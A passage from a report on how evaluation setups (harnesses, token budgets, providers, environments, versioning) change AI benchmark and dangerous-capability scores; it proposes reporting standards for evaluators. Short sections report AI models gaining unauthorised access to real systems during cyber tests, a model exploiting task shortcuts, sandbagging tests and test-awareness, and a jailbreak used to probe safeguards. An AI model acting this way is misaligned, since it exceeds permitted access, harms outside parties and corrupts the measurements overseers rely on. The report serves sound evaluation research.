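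Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the harness version, dataset version and environment identifier with every submission. They also propose that submitters include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. That would give readers a baseline from the same team, though the team could still choose a flattering one.

### Epoch AI's change of method

When an evaluator changes its setup and retests the same models, the difference in scores shows how much the results depend on the setup. On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. Epoch AI reported in its change log that performance improved "significantly".

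The models hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the setup. Epoch AI changed three parts of the setup at once, so the result can't show which of them mattered. Epoch AI's standard chart now includes only results from the new version. A chart that combined both versions would have shown a jump in February that didn't come from better models.

Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had already reported that some models often failed trials in the organisation's earlier harness because they couldn't call its tools. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch AI's setup, while DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with Agentless, which leads the model through fixed stages and so depends less on its ability to choose and call tools. The scores may also differ for other reasons, since different organisations ran the tests.

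The 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out affect scores much less. Epoch AI calculated that dropping them would change GPT-5 mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In the worst case, a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these 16 would gain 3.2 points.

In a review of what makes benchmark scores hard to compare, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent good enough for comparing models, but recommends products like Claude Code for finding out what the best agents can do.

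### The same model from different providers

Many companies host open-weight models, so an evaluator has to choose a provider. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It kept everything else the same and averaged four runs for each pairing of model and provider. Every model's score depended on the provider, some more than others.

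Most of the problems Epoch AI identified were unrelated to the model's knowledge. Some providers refused requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or incomplete answers, or cut answers off at a lower token limit than advertised. In one case, an intermediary failed to pass the reasoning setting correctly to Amazon's service, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

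In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its normal published scores, it usually retries until no errors remain. The experiment therefore tests the providers' reliability well, but it exaggerates the differences that a careful evaluator would publish. Less careful evaluators could still publish scores containing such errors, especially for new models. Providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3.

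A provider can also change the model itself. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers had replaced a model's weights without telling users or changing the name. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, could answer requests for a single model name with copies stored at different numerical precision. Two evaluators who requested the same model might therefore have tested slightly different ones.

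The interface through which a harness contacts the model also affects scores. Epoch AI cites claims from two developers. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and MiniMax says its own interface raised its model's score on τ-bench by 23 points compared with the standard one. Both companies want developers to adopt their interfaces, but their figures are still a good reason for evaluators to test the recommended interface before concluding that a model is weak.

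Provider errors probably matter more in agent tests than on GPQA-Diamond, because a single trial may need a hundred replies or more.

### The release tables of September 2026

In the first week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all published benchmark tables for new models. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, traced where the numbers came from. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the new models scored as follows:

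| Developer | Model | Score on DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% |

Each of these numbers comes from a separate launch, not from one controlled test, and the companies disclosed only part of their setups. The numbers therefore aren't a reliable ranking.

The companies also took many of their competitors' scores from other sources. Google took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard of the company DataCurve, their Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores from the official leaderboard, and most of their other scores from the developers' own reports. Meta used its own tests, official leaderboards and developers' reports. Four Terminal-Bench scores in OpenAI's table match those in Anthropic's, and another matches one in Google's. Marie infers from such matches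 that OpenAI copied the numbers.

Reusing a published score can be fairer than testing a competitor's model in an unfamiliar setup. But the comparison is unfair when a company runs its new model with the latest harness and the highest effort setting, then compares the result with an older score that someone else obtained at a lower effort setting.

Copied scores can also make a result look better supported than it is. Anthropic and Google both list a score of 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate a computer. Google copied the number from Anthropic's announcement, so the two tables contain only one measurement. Meta's table lists 68.3% for the same model.

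The discrepancy is much larger on AutomationBench:

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 leads in both tables, by 7.3 points in Anthropic's and 3.6 in Meta's. But comparing Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for GPT-5.6 Sol would make GPT-5.6 Sol look almost 20 points better. Marie attributes the discrepancy to some difference in benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring. The published scores don't show which, and finding out would require running both models in both setups.

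Some launch figures don't allow even this cross-check. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 included a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and no description of the tasks, so nobody outside the company can test how much of the 4.6-point gain depends on the setup.

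## How setup affects evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Governments and AI companies test whether a model could help cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or act on its own at a dangerous level. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on cyber tasks, chemistry and biology, and autonomy. Its autonomy tests include simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the nonprofit evaluator METR focused on AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast and on models that replicate outside human control. Results like these help developers decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs.

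Evaluators of dangerous capabilities compare a model's score with a threshold, so a setup that lowers the score can make a dangerous model look safe. This can happen when the harness lacks a tool, the budget runs out or the environment is broken. Evaluators call this under-elicitation, meaning that the test fails to bring out what the model can do. Such limits matter less on an ordinary benchmark if they lower every model's score equally, because the ranking stays the same.

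Rare successes also matter more here than on a leaderboard, because an attacker can often try again. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. An evaluator who ran ten trials of the same agent would see no successes 60% of the time.

### Safety arguments that depend on limited capability

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals or behaving in ways their developer didn't intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training.

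An underestimate of capability would therefore weaken the conclusion. Gaps in a model's safeguards matter less if the model can't cause a catastrophe even when it tries, but if it can, the argument has to rest on the safeguards and the training. The review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and accepted its capability measurements.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the same structure. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), and its first listed limitation is that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. OpenAI's July 2026 post on SWE-Bench Pro warned more generally that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

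Some of these judgments are about models close to a threshold, where even a moderate measurement error can change the answer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

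Better elicitation can't help once the tasks are too easy to show a model's limits. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

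### METR's change of evaluation software

METR summarises a model's abilities as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It based its finding of low risk partly on what that figure might be six months later.

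In January 2026, METR moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. To check the effect, METR (2026) compared five models on the same older set of tasks under both systems. The table gives the models' time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
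| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts, and that Vivaria's harness had for some reason elicited slightly better performance. Sonnet 4.5's rise was about as large as GPT-4o's fall but wasn't significant. Time horizon estimates for strong models are imprecise because they depend on a few long tasks, and the old task set had only 14 that would take a person eight hours or more.

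Converting these changes into time gives a sense of their size. METR estimates that the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, o3's 17% drop equals about five weeks of progress, and an evaluator who measured a model at half its true horizon would underestimate it by more than four months of progress.

The effect on o3 didn't persist when METR revised its task set, which grew from 170 to 228 tasks. On the new set, o3's horizon was 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. Changing the tasks while keeping Vivaria had a larger effect, raising the horizon from 94 minutes to 116. With both the new tasks and the switch to Inspect, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the tasks and to chance.

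The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also changed, from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates cover slightly different sets of models. Most new horizon estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals, and METR didn't announce a change in any risk judgment.

### METR's harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

METR usually tests models in two general harnesses of its own. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated one. Since Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their commercial harnesses, critics suspected that METR was underestimating the models.

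In February, METR (2026) compared two commercial harnesses with alternatives, running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which favours neither harness. Codex outperformed Triframe in only 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant.

METR looked for technical faults by reading trials in which the commercial harnesses had done much worse than its own. For example, the grader had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. This search could only help the commercial harnesses, which makes the finding that they did not outperform METR's more convincing.

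When METR raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, a preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed, so a short budget wasn't the explanation either.

Commercial harnesses are designed for interactive use. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes completed its plan, noticed that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Results might differ on other tasks, as they did on CORE-Bench Hard, where Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in a research harness.

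METR's findings therefore support its existing estimates for these two models, though they don't prove that the harnesses are equal. METR also found preliminary signs that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If this pattern is real, testing both models in the same harness would underestimate one of them.

### Token budgets in cyber tests

The largest measured effects come from UK AISI's cyber tests. Many of these are capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a practice system to find hidden text. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes tests with the security company Irregular that allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

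Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A limit of a few million tokens therefore saves an evaluator money over thousands of trials, but even a poorly funded attacker could spend more than that on one target.

The token budget also changes time horizons. For cyber tasks, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The estimate for the frontier as a whole rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

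The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to UK AISI's earlier horizon estimates, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens. The lower figures may also be inaccurate, because the institute estimated them by cutting off longer runs instead of running agents under a smaller token limit.

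A token cap lowers success rates most on long tasks because they need more tokens. UK AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

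A fixed token cap can also hide progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Over the past year, the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, if horizons doubled every eight months at the smaller budget, they would double every five months at the larger one.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the underlying results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each task. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are lower bounds. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

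These gains don't extend to every subject. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from about 16 million tokens, the top of the usual range, to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On Terminal-Bench, raising it from about 7 million to 10 million added 1.3. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, gained 0.3 points from a budget hundreds of times the usual one, while Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, gained almost 12. The cyber results therefore don't show whether a biology evaluation would respond to more tokens in the same way.

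The high-budget tests also let agents submit repeatedly, and in the cyber tests agents received confirmation when they had succeeded. Such feedback is fairly realistic for a break-in, since an attacker can usually tell whether it has worked, but less realistic for a biology question. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when they didn't.

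UK AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets. In a hypothetical example, it warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million and so cross a risk threshold. Neither of its posts on budgets names a model whose risk rating changed.

### Joint tests by government institutes

When several institutes test the same model, differences between their results show how much the setup matters. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation institutions, counts three joint exercises published by the international network of AI safety institutes and finds none later than July 2025. It also notes that the United States didn't take part in the third.

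The first was a pilot in late 2024, in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the open model Llama 3.1 405B on ordinary question sets, without agents. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9% on school mathematics, while the US institute got 96.4%. The teams shared their code and found differences in how they extracted answers and how much text they allowed. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

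The US and UK institutes tested the same model on a reading test, and it scored 82.7 in the US evaluation and 73.3 in the UK one. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its prompts. The gap shows that elicitation effort can change a score by more than 9 points, even on a simple test.

The third exercise, in July 2025, did test agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes cyber tests of two unnamed open models, E and F. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute used 79 tasks from InterCode and 40 harder ones from Cybench, in a version that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had built. After running a common baseline, each institute varied different settings, so the results reflect the effect of the settings more than any difference between institutes.

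Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million added almost no successes. Model E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself, and extra tokens led to more repetition. Newer models did benefit from more tokens in later tests by UK AISI, which dates the change to around November 2025. A token limit that was adequate for one generation of models can therefore be too low for the next.

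Model F often stopped early because its harness included a command for giving up, and it abandoned about 40% of its failed attempts. McFadyen and colleagues' harness instead prompted agents to refine their answer or try another approach, which may elicit more capability from a model that gives up easily.

Changing the prompts or removing one of the tools had no statistically significant effect in the exercise. Agents that lost their Python tool, for example, ran Python from the command line. Higher temperatures hurt only Model E, according to the detailed results. Its average InterCode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The summary incorrectly names Model F as the affected model.

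Faults in the environment may have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files and timeouts, in 13% of Model E's failed InterCode attempts and 40% of Model F's. Both agents failed all ten attempts at one task, and in the attempt that Seah and colleagues examined, the agent failed to download a file that was available on the web. Another task's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts.

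With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode tasks and Model F about 57%. If every flagged attempt would otherwise have succeeded, the faults lowered Model E's score by about 4 points and Model F's by about 17, enough to put Model F behind. The actual effect is surely smaller, since a keyword search flags some attempts wrongly and agents could often work around the faults. The institutes were studying methods and didn't set out to rate the models, so no safety conclusion changed.

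Another part of the exercise shows how a broken tool can make a model look safe. The institutes tested in several languages whether agents would resist fraud and requests to leak private information. On the privacy tasks, one model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which analysed the Farsi results, suspected that the model was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. Agents also often failed to run the translated tools, which left harmful tasks half finished. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

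### Internet access in cyber tests

Evaluators sometimes misunderstand their own test environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. The test instructions said the agent was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of trials with internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that group.

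Anthropic studied how the models behaved in these incidents, not how the incidents affected test scores. But an agent with an unintended connection may fail because it uses its budget on the wrong systems, or succeed because it finds information it wasn't supposed to have. Either way, its score doesn't measure the skill the designers meant to test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a July 2026 UK AISI test. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. UK AISI has since stopped allowing internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This protects outsiders but also changes what agents can do, so evaluators should be careful when comparing scores from before and after the change.

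### What evaluators have to borrow from coding benchmarks

Direct evidence is limited. METR compared five models across two software systems and two models across harnesses, and the third joint exercise tested two open models on cyber tasks. UK AISI's budget experiments covered more models, but they also mainly concern one dangerous capability. None of these experiments varied the setup of a test of whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, and none isolated the effect of memory limits, the operating system or the company hosting the model.

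For those factors, evaluators have to rely on ordinary coding benchmarks. The same mechanisms should apply to tests of dangerous capabilities, since a cyber agent also loses its trial if the system kills its container. But the sizes of the effects may differ. Resources mattered much more on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench, and those results don't show how much they would matter on a cyber or biology test.

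Average effects on coding benchmarks can also understate how much setup matters when a test checks whether a model has reached a capability threshold. A few tasks accounted for most of the gain that Gupta and colleagues measured after removing limits. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, such tasks may determine whether a model counts as dangerous. If the setup makes them impossible, the average score may fall by only a few points, but the evaluator loses the evidence needed to make that judgment.

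## What a standard for dangerous-capability evaluations would need

The right setup for an evaluation depends on the question it is meant to answer. Comparing the capabilities of two models requires the same setup for both. Estimating how much harm a skilled user could do with a model requires the strongest setup that a realistic user could build. Measuring how fast capabilities are rising requires a setup that stays the same over time, or some way to link old results to new ones.

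OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly distinguishes between claims about capability, comparisons and claims about safeguards, and recommends a type of harness for each. For testing safeguards, it recommends a harness as good as the attacker's. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a jailbreak (a way around the model's refusals) that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that applied the jailbreak throughout long conversations. Testing with simple prompts alone could have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

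### The case for one shared harness

*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues for a unified framework because of the risk of confounding. Using the same setup also makes it easier for another laboratory to check a result.

A shared setup also saves money. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing for about 300,000 trials, even though each model ran in only two harnesses. Adding a third harness for every model would have increased the number of trials by half.

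A shared harness can favour some models. OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents because it is open source. On PolyWorkBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 22 points lower in Codex than in Claude Code, so choosing Codex could give OpenAI's models an advantage. A harness from a neutral organisation would remove the conflict of interest, but it could still suit one model better than another.

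A harness's assumptions about what a model needs also go out of date, and Zhang and colleagues cite an Anthropic product that keeps the model and harness separate for that reason. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long conversation and kept the relevant information. An evaluator who had standardized the harness when agents could manage only short tasks might have left that feature out.

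The most serious objection to using a shared harness for dangerous-capability evaluations is that it can understate what a model can do. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. If a safety policy had set a threshold at 50%, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model crossed it.

### Taking the best of many setups

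Attackers can choose whichever harness works best, so an evaluator might test several and report the highest score. But the best of several scores tends to be too high, as it does on leaderboards.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a simulated attack, whichever of five harnesses it uses. The evaluator runs ten trials in each. If *F*(*k*) is the chance of at most *k* successes in one harness, the expected number of successes in the best harness is

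(1 − *F*(0)^5) + (1 − *F*(1)^5) + … + (1 − *F*(9)^5)

This comes to about 2.2 successes in ten trials, more than twice the true rate.

| What the evaluator reports | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One harness chosen in advance | 10% |
| The best of five harnesses | 22% |
| The worst of five harnesses | 1% |
| A fresh run in the winning harness | 10% |

A fresh run removes the bias because the evaluator chose the harness before seeing the new results, but it needs enough trials. If the true success rate is 10%, ten new trials would have a 35% chance of containing no successes, while 100 would give a standard error of 3 percentage points.

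A developer who wanted a model to look safe could report the results from the worst of the five harnesses. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether disclosure alone can prevent developers from choosing harnesses strategically. Disclosure would at least have to cover every setup the developer tried, including those it abandoned.

The bias is smaller when one harness is much better than the others, since the best harness then usually gets the top score. The bias doesn't affect the claim that an attack is possible, because one genuine success proves it, however many other harnesses failed. The success rate matters for estimating how practical the attack is, and OpenAI recommends considering the expected cost per success. If each attempt costs $10, a measured success rate of 22% implies about $45 per success, while the true rate of 10% implies $100.

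Searching for a better harness can also tune it to the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite an automated search that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. The final run should use tasks that were not used in the search, because rerunning the same tasks wouldn't remove the effect of such tuning.

### A fixed setup plus a documented search

A standard could have evaluators report two scores for each model. The first would come from a common setup, so that results are comparable across models. For the second, the evaluator would spend a stated amount of effort looking for a setup in which the model performs better, record every attempt, and test the best one on new tasks.

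The difference between the scores would help show whether the common setup was adequate. If a serious search raised a model's success rate from 20% to 22%, the common setup was probably adequate for that model. If the search raised the rate to 45%, the common setup had badly underestimated the model's capability, and further searching might raise it further.

OpenAI already asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex when they test its models' capabilities, and advises them on how to get the best performance. This provides a consistent minimum for OpenAI's models. Comparing models from different companies would still require a common harness, or a small set of harnesses chosen in advance, such as METR's ReAct and Triframe.

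Testing other setups as well as the common one might cost roughly two and a half times as much as testing the common setup alone. At about $10 per attempt, as in UK AISI's cyber tests, running 60 tasks five times each in the common setup would cost $3,000. Trying six other setups twice on 20 of the tasks would cost $2,400, and running the best of them five times on the remaining 40 would cost $2,000. The total would be $7,400, excluding pay for the people who build and adjust the harnesses.

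Evaluators can't prove that no better setup exists, however many they try. When a score is still rising at the highest budget tested, as in some of UK AISI's cyber tests, OpenAI recommends reporting it as a lower bound. Even when a score levels off, the harness may be the cause, since an agent that keeps losing track of its work won't benefit much from more tokens.

The full search is most valuable when a model is close to a danger threshold. For a model far below it, the common setup with a generous budget may be enough.

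### Requirements for the test environment

A standard should require a digest for every container image, so that anyone can check whether two laboratories started from the same files. Recording a digest takes almost no effort, but someone has to keep the image available for years. A cyber test can also become easier while its image stays the same, because researchers may publish new weaknesses in the old software and later models may learn about them in training.

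The standard should also require a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher kill threshold, as Anthropic recommends. The main drawback is that this requires spare machine capacity. Evaluators should report how many trials reached the threshold, since those may have failed for lack of memory.

Evaluators should declare the network rules and test that they work. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Before each run, a short script inside the container could try to contact one permitted address and one forbidden address. The run would start only if the first attempt succeeded and the second failed. The script would take seconds, but it wouldn't catch every route out. Closing the network takes more work, because evaluators may need to host local copies of the packages that agents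 would normally download.

Before testing a model, evaluators should check that each task's reference solution passes and an empty answer fails. These checks need no model output and usually little computing. But some open-ended attack tasks have no written solution, so an expert would have to complete them first, which could take days.

The two checks can still miss faulty tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and found that at least 5 of its 25 data-changing tools didn't match their descriptions. An agent that follows a wrong description may fail, while a reference solution written by someone who knows how the tool really works still passes. The paper recommends testing the tools separately and having graders inspect the stored data instead of relying on a tool's success message.

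The standard should also require evaluators to run each task more than once. The report should give the number of successes on each task as well as the average, so that readers can see a rare success on an especially dangerous task.

Testing at a second site can reveal faults in the first laboratory's machines, such as the kernel problem that made Poolside's Tokio test fail. Repeating the whole evaluation would roughly double the computation. The second site could do less by running the reference solutions, regrading saved answers and repeating a sample of the agent trials. If both sites use the same faulty image or harness, though, their results may agree and still be wrong.

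Stored transcripts let evaluators find out why an agent passed or failed. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that human reviewers then found successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Transcripts can also reveal refusals and missing tools, which lower scores.

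Records of a model's reasoning can change how evaluators interpret a good result. Apollo, an AI safety research organisation, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test.

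Most of the work in using transcripts is reading them. When two people independently classified 200 failures for Shi and colleagues, their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then used an AI judge to classify more than 6,000 failures, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.51. Automated reading can help choose which transcripts people should check, but an important safety judgment shouldn't rest on it alone.

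### Version numbers that say what to redo

Even a good fixed setup will need repairs. Terminal-Bench's three-part version numbers tell users what to redo after each kind of change.

| Part that changes | What users should do | Examples of changes |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | Run the agents again | New tasks, corrected prompts, different tools or resources |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Regrade the saved work | Fixing a grader that is too strict or has a loophole |
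| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Reuse the old scores | New documentation, fixing an unreliable reference solution, pinning a dependency |

Evaluators can regrade only if they kept the agents' finished work. Treating a newly pinned dependency as a third-digit change carries some risk, because earlier agents may have used a different version of the package. If they did, their scores may not apply to the pinned task, and evaluators should run the agents again.

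Version 4.0 repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Two were so easy that the latest models always solved them, two caused refusals, two had public solutions, and two had problems with quality or compatibility. Removing solved tasks makes sense for a leaderboard, because they no longer distinguish between models. But in a dangerous-capability test, a task that every new model solves may be important evidence that the capability has become common. Evaluators could stop running it but should keep reporting the result. If models refuse a task, evaluators should try a version of the model without safeguards before dropping the task.

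To preserve a trend, evaluators also need to test some older models in the new setup. METR did so when it changed its tasks and software. If a developer has withdrawn the older models, evaluators can't separate the effect of the new setup from progress since the last test. A standard might therefore require developers to keep a few older models available for retesting.

### How much benchmark papers disclose

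Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave the same model scores about 10 points apart on SWE-bench Verified. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't decide which score to cite. The scores came from different harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

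They then audited the papers behind eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks that don't involve agents. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of up to five areas.

| Area | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
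| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its container image by digest, and none received credit for reporting the cost of running the models. The harness category, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, slightly raises the agent average. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the average, but by their own scores the average would fall to 0.36 without it.

One auditor gave all the scores, and some of the decisions look inconsistent. SWE-bench got half marks for model settings because its paper didn't name the software that ran its open model, but AgentBench got full marks despite the same omission. Changing either score would move the agent average by only about 0.01, so the broad result would stay the same. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor relied on the paper's abstract and the public code repository.

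The audit covered the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well companies document their tests today. It also measured only what the papers disclosed, and a careful experiment can be poorly described. Still, the missing digests would be easy to include in future.

### What the reporting proposals cover

Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a machine-readable record for every run. It includes the image digest, harness version, tools, stopping limits, model settings, date, cost and types of failure. They provide patches of about 30 lines each that make two existing harnesses write this record automatically. Their checking program finds missing fields and wrong data types, but it would accept an implausible value such as a temperature of 999.

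The Harness Card that Zhang and colleagues propose goes into more detail about how an agent works. Its seven categories are execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. For example, a card would describe how the harness shortens conversations, when it retries a failed action and which actions need human approval. This would help an engineer find out why two scores differ, but it would be less useful to an official who needs to know whether a score indicates danger.

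McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, in consultation with 23 experts. The standard's 28 criteria include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the results under other test conditions. They also cover what result would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and how the results led to the developer's overall conclusion.

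STREAM's checklist has no separate items for the container image, memory limits or network access. This makes sense for question sets, which need little software around the model. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be relatively easy to extend to cybersecurity. For agent tests, that extension should include the environment record that Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose, because readers couldn't detect a broken tool or a changed package from a description of elicitation alone.

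Detailed disclosure is already practical for ordinary benchmarks. Chlebus describes in *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations* how NVIDIA publishes the exact prompts, sampling settings and scoring configurations alongside its Nemotron 3 models. A company could produce the same kinds of files for a dangerous-capability test, even if it had to withhold some of them.

### What current rules require

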